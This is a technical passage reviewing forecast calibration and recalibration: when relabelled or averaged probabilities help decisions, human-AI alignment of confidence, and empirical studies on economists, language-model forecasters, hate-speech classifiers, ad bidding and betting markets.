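Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, give the condition under which one source is at least as valuable as another, whatever the user wants and whatever else they can see. Each message from the better source must either reveal the outcome or determine the other source's message. An original forecast always meets this condition against a relabelled version of itself, because it determines the new label. A source can be sufficient for another in Blackwell's sense without meeting the condition. Forecaster A is sufficient for D, but a 60% forecast from A doesn't determine D's forecast, so D could be more valuable to someone with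 the right additional evidence.

### Does calibration justify trust?

A user whose only information is a calibrated forecast can treat its probabilities as true. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman warns against extending this to experts who consult a model. Organisations often keep a doctor in charge of a decision because they expect the doctor to notice evidence that the model lacks. If the doctor had no further evidence, the organisation could automate the decision.

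A user with further evidence has to combine it with the forecast, and the obvious way to do this can be wrong. Suppose that each day a model gives either a 40% or a 60% chance of rain, and the user has a hunch either that rain is likely or that it is unlikely. The table shows how often it rains for each combination of forecast and hunch over 40 days.

| User's hunch | Model says 40% | Model says 60% |
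|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 1 of 10 days | 7 of 10 days |
| Likely | 7 of 10 days | 5 of 10 days |

It rains on 8 of the 20 days with a 40% forecast and on 12 of the 20 with a 60% forecast, so the model is calibrated. The hunch is informative too. If protection costs 6 and unprotected rain costs 10, the best policy is to protect only when exactly one of the model and the hunch points to rain, for a total cost of 180. Most people would find it strange to protect then but not when both point to rain. The best policy that avoids this is to protect when at least one of them points to rain, which costs 190.

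Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many such cases. They assume that a rational user who acts at given levels of the model's confidence and their own would also act if both were higher. For some calibrated models, every policy that follows this rule does worse than the best possible policy. This can happen even if the model states the exact probability given all the evidence available to it. Calling the rule "rational" is debatable, because someone who knew the frequencies in the table would break it. In practice, though, users are unlikely to discover such a counterintuitive policy.

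The problem disappears if the model is *aligned* with the user, meaning that the event never becomes less likely when the model's confidence and the user's are both higher. One way to align the model is to calibrate it separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the table, the model's 40% would become 10% when the user's hunch is "unlikely" and 70% when it is "likely", and its 60% would become 70% and 50%, respectively. The user could then take the new numbers at face value, but this correction needs the user's hunch as an extra input.

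### Experiments with people and models

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also analysed existing data on 471 people who answered questions before and after seeing a model's advice. The four tasks included naming the city in a photograph and the period of a painting. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which depends only on how well the answers sort the cases.

People did better with the advice than without it in all four tasks, but they beat the model only in the city task, where alignment was best. In the painting task, the AUC was 73% for people alone, 82% for people with advice and 87% for the model alone. The tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, so this is only weak evidence that alignment explains why people beat the model in one task and not the others.

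*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment that varied alignment within a single task, a card game with 703 participants. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. In the worst-aligned group, the cards shown underrepresented red when the pile had more red cards than the AI's probability implied, and overrepresented red when it had fewer.

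Among players who first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the better guess. But players' own evidence differed between groups, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

The comparison with a fourth group is cleaner because its players saw cards biased in the same way as in the worst-aligned group. For this fourth group, the researchers had used data from other players to correct the AI's probabilities for each level of player confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the player's first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong. Corrections that use the person's confidence can therefore help, but the gain in this experiment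 was small.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider a user who learns the outcome after every decision. If the user has 4 levels of confidence and the model states 100 different probabilities, a user without alignment may have to learn the best action for each of 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the user needs to learn only 4 thresholds, one for each level of confidence. The total regret over $T$ decisions is at least of order $\sqrt{400\,T}$ in the hardest cases without alignment, but at most of order $\sqrt{4\,T\log T}$ with perfect alignment. On data from the two earlier studies, where alignment was imperfect, simulated learners who assumed perfect alignment could still do better than those who did not.

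People can also give good advice too little weight, and exaggerating the advice may then improve their answers. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the same four kinds of task. Earlier participants had changed their answers only about half of the time after seeing roughly calibrated advice. The researchers fitted a statistical model of these reactions and used it to choose a more confident version of the advice that recommended the same answer. They then randomly assigned new participants to see the original or the exaggerated version.

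The exaggerated advice led to more accurate final answers in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain came from persuading people to follow advice that was usually better than their own judgement, so it doesn't contradict the data processing argument. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and none of the tasks involved experts. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggeration can mislead users and say that the method isn't ready for practical use. Exaggeration could also harm someone with a high threshold, as Forecaster F's overstated 90% did.

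### Users with limited abilities

The data processing argument assumes that working out the best use of a forecast takes no effort, which can be unrealistic. For example, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could in principle decrypt it, but most readers can use only the plain text.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the user's limits into account. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of rules that the user is able to apply to turn a message into a probability. The set must include the option of ignoring the message. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ be the best expected logarithmic score that these rules can achieve with the message, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ the best without it. The usable information is the difference:

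$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase it.

Suppose a user can only believe Forecaster A or ignore A and use the base rate. Believing A gives a logarithmic score of 1.33 bits (lower is better), and the base rate gives 0.88, so the user ignores A and the usable information is zero. After perfect recalibration, believing A gives 0.67 bits, and the usable information rises to the full 0.21 bits.

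Xu and colleagues describe such increases in usable information as violations of the data processing inequality, as does *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. This description is more accurate, since the inequality applies to mutual information, which processing doesn't increase.

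Relabelling can increase the usable information only if users can't do the relabelling themselves. If they can, they can relabel the original forecast and then do whatever a user of the new forecast would do, as in the proof for decisions.

People rarely lack the computing power to correct a single probability, because anyone can look up 90% in a short table and read it as 60%. They are more likely to fail because they don't know the table, act out of habit or lack time. Computing power matters more when the message is complicated. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photograph, whose raw pixels are hard to use directly. A program that extracts shapes and textures makes the photograph easier to classify, even though that information was already in the pixels.

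### Recalibrating before averaging

Users often see only the average of several forecasts. Suppose forecasters J and K receive the same signal each day, and it rains on 80% of days after one signal and 20% after the other. J gives the correct probability. K reverses the signals, saying 20% when J says 80% and 80% when J says 20%. Their average is always 50%, so it carries no information about rain. If the signals are equally common, the average is already calibrated, and recalibrating it can't help.

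If K's forecasts are corrected before averaging, both forecasters give probabilities of 80% or 20%, and so does their average. The average then provides 0.28 bits of information about rain, up from zero. If protection costs 4 and unprotected rain costs 10, the lowest possible expense over 100 days falls from 400 to 300.

Any average of the recalibrated forecasts is a function of the two originals, so the data processing inequality still applies to the pair, and someone who sees both J and K gains nothing from recalibration. But averaging loses information, and recalibrating the forecasts first changes which information is lost. Recalibration can therefore make the average more useful for decisions, even for users who know how often it rains after each value of the average.

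Recalibrating forecasters before averaging their forecasts can also make the average less useful. Suppose it rains exactly when two independent fair coins land differently. One forecaster says 40% or 60% depending on the first coin, and another does the same with the second. Their average is 50% when the coins differ and 40% or 60% when they match, so a user who knows this can predict the weather perfectly from the average. Neither coin alone helps predict rain, so perfectly recalibrating each forecaster first would make both forecasts, and their average, 50% every day.

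### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious

Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, describe two calibrated forecasters who cover three periods of equal length:

| Period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average | True chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Late | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

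It rains on 4/9 of all days, and the average forecast is always too close to that base rate. Suppose each period has 30 days, protection costs 6 per day, and rain on an unprotected day costs 10. Someone who believes the average never protects and pays 400 in total. Relabelling 1/2 as 2/3 and 1/3 as 0 reduces the total to 360. Following either forecaster alone costs 380.

The same happens with any two calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree. Let $M$ be the average of their forecasts $X_1$ and $X_2$. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so the covariance of $M$ with the outcome is the average of the two variances, $v$. But the variance of $M$ is smaller than $v$, because disagreements partly cancel:

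$$\operatorname{Var}(M)=v-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}(X_1-X_2)^2.$$

The best straight line for predicting the outcome from $M$ therefore has the slope

$$\frac{v}{v-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}(X_1-X_2)^2}>1.$$

A calibrated forecast has a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means the frequency of rain is further from the base rate than $M$ is. In the example the slope is 4, so the average should be four times as far from 4/9 as it is.

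*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves more generally that the excess caution is twice the forecasters' expected disagreement. For two forecasters and the Brier score, the average therefore scores better than its own probabilities imply by $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}(X_1-X_2)^2$, which is 0.037 in the example.

Averaging can still be worthwhile. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which averages five runs of an AI system on each question, proves that the average forecast's Brier score is never worse than the runs' average score. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes Hora's finding that averaging can even improve calibration if the individual forecasters are overconfident. Averaging makes the forecast more cautious, which offsets their overconfidence.

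The caution is needed because forecasters have different evidence. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two calibrated doctors. One looks only at a patient's scan and the other only at a blood test, and both give a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would presumably be more confident than either doctor, but the average is still 90%. Satopää shows that an average gives the right weight to evidence all the forecasters share, but too little to evidence only one of them has. The median and other kinds of average don't solve the problem. An average that always lies strictly between the highest and lowest forecasts when they differ can't use all the forecasters' evidence in any realistic case.

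### How far to push an average, and in which direction

A common remedy is to make the average more extreme, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. This relabels the average, so it can correct the caution but can't recover information lost in averaging. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a more flexible correction, which passes the average through a curve with two adjustable numbers. If both are 1, the average stays the same.

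How far to push depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and the right direction depends on where they started. If the scan and the blood test are independent among healthy patients and among ill ones, the combined odds are

$$\frac{\text{first doctor's odds}\times\text{second doctor's odds}}{\text{odds before either test}}.$$

Each doctor gives odds of 9 to 1 that the patient is healthy. If half of all patients are healthy, the combined chance is about 99%. But if 95% of patients are healthy, each test lowered the chance from 95% to 90%, and the two together lower it to 81%. Moving the average of 90% further from 50% would then make the forecast worse.

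Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, therefore push the aggregate forecast away from an estimate of the forecasters' shared starting probability. To estimate it, they ask each person for a forecast and for a guess at the other people's average forecast. Someone with no private evidence should give the shared starting probability in answer to both. The researchers fit a line that predicts the guesses from the forecasts, and use the point where the two are equal as their estimate.

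Suppose the starting point is 70% and the average forecast is 60%. Doubling the average's distance from 50% on the log-odds scale would raise it to 69%. Doubling its distance from 70% would instead lower it to 49%, which fits the private evidence better because that evidence has moved people down from 70%. Peker and Wilkening's preliminary tests suggest that their method improves calibration. It is another correction with an extra input, since it adds information to the average by using people's guesses about each other's forecasts.

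Guo and colleagues ask what someone can do with several forecasts when all that person knows is that each forecaster is calibrated. In the example with three periods, this is enough to work out the true chances of rain without observing the weather. Forecaster 1 says 2/3 only in the late period, so the chance of rain there must be 2/3. Forecaster 2's forecast gives the chance for the early period in the same way. Forecaster 1 says 1/3 in both the early and middle periods, so their chances must average 1/3, which means the chance in the middle period is zero.

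Calibration usually doesn't determine how often the event follows each combination of forecasts. In that case, Guo and colleagues choose the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the possibilities compatible with calibration. If the forecasters are exactly calibrated, this guarantee is at least as good as the result of following the best single forecaster. It can be worse than the result for someone who knows the actual frequencies. If the combinations come from a stable distribution, users can learn the policy from the forecasts alone, which helps when outcomes arrive late or never.

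*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) studies the harder problem of combining forecasts without knowing either the starting probability or how the forecasters' evidence is related. This is difficult because, as in the example of the two doctors, the same pair of 90% forecasts can justify a combined forecast of 99% or 81%.

If past outcomes are available, an analyst can learn how to combine the forecasts instead. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for language models, using weights learned from earlier forecasts to combine either the probabilities or their log-odds. On the log-odds scale, the right weights for the two doctors are 1 and 1, plus a constant that subtracts the starting log-odds. For J and K, a weight of −1 on K would undo the reversal. With a method that allows only positive weights, the analyst would have to leave K out or correct K's forecasts first.

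## How much has recalibration helped in practice?

Most studies of recalibration report how much it improves a score. Fewer calculate how much someone would have gained by acting on the corrected forecasts. That gain can be small even when the score improves a lot, because many corrections don't change any action.

### Economists and tournament forecasters

Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters for the probabilities that inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area will fall within each of several ranges. Han and Budescu recalibrated the forecasts that 99 of these forecasters made between 2001 and 2017. For a yes-or-no event, their method multiplies the log-odds by a number $\gamma$, so a $\gamma$ above 1 makes the forecasts more extreme. This is the same as temperature scaling with $T=1/\gamma$.

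They first chose the best $\gamma$ for each forecast after learning the outcome, which improved the scores by an average of 45% to 57%, depending on the indicator. Nobody could achieve this improvement in advance. For a yes-or-no event, choosing $\gamma$ this way would turn a 60% forecast into 100% if the event happened and 50% if it didn't.

In a more realistic test, they took $\gamma$ from earlier forecasts with the same horizon, whose outcomes were already known. The table shows average scores before and after this correction, measured with a version of the Brier score for ordered ranges (lower is better).

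| Forecasts for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| The next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| The year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

Scores for the current year improved by about a third for all three indicators, but scores for the year after next got worse by 16% to 48%. This is probably because corrections for distant forecasts rely on older evidence. An analyst has to wait two years to learn how a two-year forecast turned out, and by then the forecasters' errors may have changed.

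The correction improved 79% of the 9,667 forecasts for the current year. These forecasts concern only about 50 annual outcomes, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study measured scores, not decisions, and did not split the scores into calibration and refinement. Because $\gamma$ varied with the quarter and the horizon, the correction depended on more than the stated probabilities and could have changed refinement.

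Han and Budescu also summarise earlier work on a geopolitical forecasting tournament with more than 2,000 participants. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that making the pooled forecasts more extreme improved their accuracy. Jonathan Baron and colleagues found that pooled forecasts from experts needed less of this adjustment than those from non-experts, and that medians needed less than means. In a study by Brandon Turner and colleagues, the best method corrected each person's probabilities and then averaged the log-odds. Han and Budescu also cite a 2018 study of intelligence analysts by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami as evidence that transforming people's probabilities can improve accuracy.

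These improvements were again in accuracy, and their effect on decisions was not measured. Averaging forecasts makes the combined forecast too cautious, and some of the benefit in the tournament probably came from correcting this, so the benefit doesn't show that the individual forecasters were badly calibrated.

### Language models

Recalibration improves a language model's score much more when the model is poorly calibrated to begin with. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared four models that had not been trained for its prediction task with three that had. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of the models without this training by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of the trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007.

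Recalibration hardly changed the models' ability to rank cases, moving the AUC by at most 0.003. The AUC could change only because the study fitted a separate correction for each subject area, which can reorder forecasts from different areas. Recalibration removed most of the untrained models' disadvantage, but afterward the best trained model still had a Brier score of 0.171, against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5.

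Recalibration has had mixed results for systems that forecast world events, and a correction that suits one forecaster can be wrong for another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several forecasts for each question. Applying Platt scaling to the average gave the lowest Brier score of the corrections it compared. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed correction from earlier work, which multiplies the log-odds by $\sqrt3$ to push forecasts away from 50%. This slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

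The fixed correction also made the forecasts less consistent with each other. The squared error between the forecasts for events and for their opposites rose by 61%. For example, if a model gives an event a 55% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, the two add up to 105%. Multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt3$ raises the 55% to about 59% and leaves the 50% unchanged, so the total rises to about 109%.

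Recalibration may help less when a model can already see other good forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports no statistically clear overall gain from Platt scaling for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the gains were small. On a 100-point scale based on the Brier score, they were 1.48 points when the model couldn't see a crowd's forecasts and 0.72 points when it could. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

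Adding information sometimes helped more than recalibrating existing forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrated probabilities from an outside source and reported Brier scores of 0.0757 with Platt scaling and 0.0756 with isotonic regression. A method that also used a language model's forecasts scored 0.0732 on the same 4,974 questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compared individually recalibrated weaker language models with pairs of combined models. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 comparisons. Neither result measures how much users' decisions would change.

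### Wagers against the uncorrected forecast

One way to make a score more concrete is to let the corrected forecast bet against the original. Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, base their test on a betting rule that John Kelly published in 1956. A bookmaker believes that outcome $i$ has probability $g_i$ and pays $1/g_i$ for each unit bet on it. A bettor believes the probability is $h_i$ and puts that share of their wealth on outcome $i$. If $i$ happens, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by $h_i/g_i$. With true probabilities $p_i$, the average growth in bits is therefore

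$$\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{h_i}{g_i}.$$

This equals the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores. For Forecaster A, perfect recalibration improves the score from 1.33 to 0.67 bits. Someone who uses the corrected forecasts to bet against a bookmaker who believes A would therefore multiply their wealth by about 1.6 a day in the long run.

Graziani and colleagues tested recalibration on two sets of real forecasts. The first set gave probability distributions for a voltage in a chaotic electrical circuit less than a millisecond ahead, and these distributions were too wide. A bettor using the corrected forecasts gained about 0.6 bits a round on average, enough to multiply their wealth by 1.5, but could lose up to about 2.3 bits in a single round.

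The second set of forecasts came from five climate models and predicted the sea temperatures that mark El Niño, up to 11 months ahead. They tended to be too high. The researchers learned a correction from 64 past forecasts and tested it on 74 others for each lead time. Average winnings were between 0.2 and 0.6 bits a round. But the errors were correlated over more than 15 months, so the 74 monthly forecasts provide far less evidence than 74 independent ones would.

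Recalibration did not reduce refinement in either test, because the correction multiplies the probability around each percentile of a forecast by a positive factor, and anyone who knows the factors can reverse it. The winnings came from a bookmaker who used the original forecasts without correcting them. A bookmaker who knew the forecasters' record could have made the same correction and lost nothing on average.

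### Deciding what counts as hate speech

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025). They considered a platform deciding whether each post is hate speech. Missing hate speech damages the platform's reputation, and wrongly flagging a harmless post drives away users. They tested six existing language models on 14 datasets, with 11 decision thresholds between 1% and 99%. For each combination, they calculated the result of taking the model's probabilities at face value, both before and after recalibration.

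As in the cost–loss problem, recalibration helps the platform only on forecasts it moves across the decision threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated this gain from each model's record, and their estimates explained 88% of the variation in the actual gain from isotonic regression. Standard measures of calibration error, which do not take the threshold into account, had very little relation to the gain.

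Isotonic regression led to better decisions than the other four recalibration methods, including newer ones, and was at least ten times as fast. Larger improvements came from methods that used the text again, such as retraining the language model's last layer or training a second model on both the text and the original forecasts.

These methods can reduce grouping loss, which recalibration leaves in place. In the language of the cost–loss problem, let $L$ be the unprotected loss and $t=C/L$ the threshold. Let $G$ be the variance of the true chances among cases with the same forecast, and $p$ their average. The researchers proved that, even after perfect recalibration, the grouping costs the user at most

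$$\frac{L}{2}\left(\sqrt{G+(p-t)^2}-|p-t|\right)$$

per case. Take the earlier forecaster who says 50% every time, although half of the cases have a 90% chance and half a 10% chance. Here $G=0.16$. If protection costs 4 and the unprotected loss is 10, the user always protects and pays 4. Someone who could tell the groups apart would protect only the first and pay 2.5 on average. The difference is 1.5, just below the upper limit of 1.56. If protection costs 9.5 instead, nobody should protect in either group, and the grouping costs nothing.

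The formula implies that if a forecast's true frequency is close to the user's threshold, recalibrating it can help only a little, but separating the cases behind it may help a lot. Separating them can take a lot of computing time, though. The slowest method in the experiment took about ten million times as much as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately within groups of similar texts took less time than that method but brought smaller gains.

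### Bidding for advertisements

A company that bids for online advertising space often sets its bid by multiplying the forecast chance of a click by the value of a click. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested whether recalibration makes such bids more profitable. The data covered 40 million advertisements shown over ten days in 2014. Liu trained three models, recalibrated their forecasts for each test day using data from the previous six hours, and replayed the day as a simulated auction. The bidder won whenever its bid exceeded a randomly drawn market price, and paid that price.

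Recalibration changed the bidder's profit by between −0.21% and +0.26% across 48 combinations of model, day and method. Many of these gains and losses were too large to be explained by chance in the test data.

The effects were small partly because the original forecasts were already close to calibrated. Their expected calibration error was about 1 percentage point or less, compared with an average click rate of 17%. Small errors also reduce profit very little in this kind of auction. Suppose a click is worth 1, its true chance is 17%, and the market price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bid of $b$ then earns $0.17b-b^2/2$ on average, which is highest at $b=0.17$. Bidding 0.18 reduces the profit by only 0.3%. A slightly wrong bid changes who wins only when the price is close to the click's expected value, where winning adds or loses almost nothing on average.

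Liu also tested corrections that used each day's own clicks, which a real bidder couldn't have known. Isotonic regression fitted this way raised profit in all 24 combinations of model and day, but only slightly. Replacing every forecast in a bin with the bin's click rate for that day lowered profit in all 24, even though the click rates were exact, because the 15 bins merged forecasts that should have led to different bids. By contrast, the ordinary corrections changed the AUC by at most 0.0002, so they barely affected the ranking.

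A bidder who knew exactly which advertisements people would click could have earned between 1.75 and 1.97 times the original profit. Relabelling forecasts cannot provide that information, and no realistic forecaster could provide all of it, so this range overstates the profit to be gained from better models.

The ordinary corrections also made calibration worse in about a third of cases. For one model on one day, Platt scaling doubled the calibration error. The correction raised the forecasts because the model had forecast too few clicks on the evening Liu used to fit it, but the model forecast too many the next day.

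Fitting the corrections to 12 hours of data instead of 6 reduced the number of harmful corrections from between 13 and 17 out of 36 to between 3 and 5 on the days with a fixed test period. Most of the benefit came from covering more hours rather than from having more data. A 5% sample spread over the 12 hours achieved 88% of the improvement that the full data achieved compared with fitting to a single hour. But fitting to 24 hours caused more harm than fitting to 12.

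### Treatment decisions

In medicine, recalibration could change many decisions. In the heart disease example, the model that overestimated risk would select nearly twice as many men for treatment as the well-calibrated one. Because the example compares two different models, it only suggests what recalibrating one of them might do. Van Calster and Vickers studied the effect of miscalibration on net benefit directly, but with simulated patients.

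### Betting against a market

Betting against a prediction market or bookmaker is a harder test of recalibration than betting against someone who believes the uncorrected forecast, because market and bookmaker prices are often good forecasts. Whether recalibration helps in these bets depends on how the bettor chooses their stakes.

Suppose a contract pays 1 if it rains, and its price is always 0.30, the base rate. Forecaster F gives a 90% chance of rain on 40 days, when the true frequency is 60%, and a correct 10% on the other 60. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, study a strategy that buys $2(x-q)$ contracts when the forecast is $x$ and the price is $q$. A negative number means betting against rain. If $y$ is the outcome, the profit is

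$$2(x-q)(y-q)=(q-y)^2-(x-y)^2+(x-q)^2.$$

The first two terms are the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, and the third is the squared difference between their forecasts. A bettor using F's forecasts earns $0.210-0.186+0.168=0.192$ a day on average. After perfect recalibration, F's Brier score improves, but the squared difference shrinks by more, so the profit falls to $0.210-0.150+0.060=0.120$. The bettor buys only half as many contracts on the 40 days when rain is underpriced.

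This is consistent with the result that perfect recalibration never lowers the average outcome for someone who believes the forecasts, because that result applies to users who choose the action with the best expected outcome. A bettor who cared only about average profit would not limit their stakes in this way.

For a bettor who follows Kelly's rule, recalibrating F raises the growth of their wealth from about 0.03 bits a day (2%) to 0.21 bits (16%). Overconfidence hurts this bettor much more because they stake their whole wealth each day, and a 90% forecast leads them to put only 10% of it on the other outcome.

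Gu and colleagues applied both kinds of strategy to 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models on prediction-market questions. Kelly's rule performed particularly poorly, which they attribute to its sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. With the strategy based on the Brier score, one version of GPT-5.5 made a simulated return of 16.8% even though its forecasts scored worse than the market's, because they differed from the market's by enough to make up for the worse score. The simulation assumed that bets don't move prices. The researchers didn't recalibrate the models, so their results show how stakes affect profits but not how much recalibration would have helped.

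In football forecasting, too, calibration and profit did not go together. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.022 for its model, against 0.013 for the betting market. The model still made a simulated return of 1.4% over 280 matches when each bet had the same potential payout, and 1.0% with Kelly's rule. A simpler version made 1.0% with fixed payouts but lost 1.9% with Kelly's rule, and returns this small could be luck.

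In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), recalibration would barely have changed the forecasts of a model of Italian league matches, since the best temperature was 0.99 and a temperature of 1 leaves forecasts unchanged. The market's final prices still gave clearly better forecasts because they were sharper, and recalibration could not have closed that gap.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents. Gemini's probabilities for its favoured outcomes were the best calibrated, but it had the worst Brier score over all outcomes. The agents' betting returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%, mainly because they chose different stakes, not because they favoured different teams. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have earned more money than any of the agents did. The ranking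 of the agents is not very informative because it is based on only 104 matches.

### Calibrated overall, wrong on the chosen bets

Forecasts can also be too low on average but much too high for the bets someone chooses to make. *JockeyBench* (2026) tested nine language models on horse races. When the models gave probabilities directly, seven of them underestimated how often their top picks won. The bettor backed a horse only if its stated probability multiplied by the payout exceeded 1. On these bets, all nine models greatly overestimated the chance of winning. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash gave the horses backed using its forecasts an average chance of 16.8%, but only 5.2% of them won.

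The bettor lost 56% of the money staked on that model's selections. Equal stakes would have lost 55%, so the problem was the choice of bets. The rule selects horses whose probability of winning is higher under the model than in the market, and the market was usually closer to the truth, so better logarithmic scores did not produce profits.

A correction based only on the stated probability is poorly suited to this problem. A stated 17% may be about right for a horse whose market odds imply 17%, but far too high for one whose odds imply 4%. Recalibration would need the market odds as an extra input to adjust the two forecasts differently.

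### From better scores to better decisions

Recalibration helped most when forecasts had a substantial error that stayed the same long enough for someone to learn and correct it. The circuit forecasts were consistently too wide, and the language models that had not been trained for their task were far from calibrated. The advertising models had little error to remove, and part of it changed direction from one day to the next. The economists' forecasts improved only for the current year, for which recent outcomes were available.

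A forecast's score can improve a lot without changing a user's decisions. In *AIA Forecaster*, most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, which recalibration pushed further from 50%. Those changes make no difference to someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds 50%.

A change in a forecast can alter a decision even if it barely affects the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* points out that raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024. But if the forecast is that a machine will keep working, that change cuts the stated chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.1%. Someone who can pay 2 to avoid a loss of 1,000 should pay at 0.5% but not at 0.1%. To estimate what recalibration is worth to such a user, an analyst needs to know the user's threshold and how many forecasts the correction moves across it.

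## Should a forecaster pursue refinement or calibration first?

A forecaster with limited time can look for better evidence or correct the probabilities already in use. The forecaster might start with the evidence because probabilities are easier to correct later. Anyone with A's record can change A's 90% to 60% and A's 60% to 10%, but no one can tell from B's record which days will be wet. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore advise forecasters to change the model if they want to lose less of the evidence, and to find better data if they want to reduce the remaining uncertainty. A forecaster might instead start with calibration because people may act on the probabilities before anyone corrects them.

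### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's theorem guarantees that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, but only by choosing some forecasts at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Each forecast probability would then differ from the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 points.

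The proof in Foster and Hart suggests a simple method for a yes-or-no event such as rain. Suppose the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tracks how often it has rained after each forecast. If one of these numbers matches how often it has rained after that forecast, the forecaster uses it. If none does, some number must have been too low and the next one up too high.

For example, suppose it has rained on 50% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 50% forecast. The 40% forecasts have been 10 points too low and the 50% forecasts 20 points too high. The forecaster then chooses the next forecast at random, giving 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Rain would worsen the record of the 40% forecasts or improve the record of the 50% forecasts, depending on which was chosen, and a dry day would do the opposite. The error at 50% is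 twice as large, but that forecast is half as likely to be chosen, so these effects cancel on average whatever the weather does. The cancellation is slightly inexact because the two forecasts are 10 points apart.

The opponent may know the method and all the past forecasts, but not the result of today's random draw. With these 11 numbers, Foster and Hart's bound puts the expected miscalibration after 10,000 days at 0.014 at most.

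This forecaster would eventually pass any test of calibration, so Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise by the Brier score. If rain is as random as a fair coin, nobody can get a long-run Brier score below 0.25. But if rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days, the chance of rain might be 90% after a dry day and then a wet one, and 10% after two wet days. The randomising forecaster never looks for such patterns, but a forecaster who notices this one can sort those days into groups with a refinement loss of only 0.09.

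The Brier score doesn't measure expertise alone either, since it ranks B above A. Refinement loss alone would be a worse test, because a forecaster can reduce it to zero by adding meaningless decimals that make every forecast unique. A fairer test is to recalibrate each forecaster's probabilities using one part of the record and compare their Brier scores on the rest.

### Calibeating

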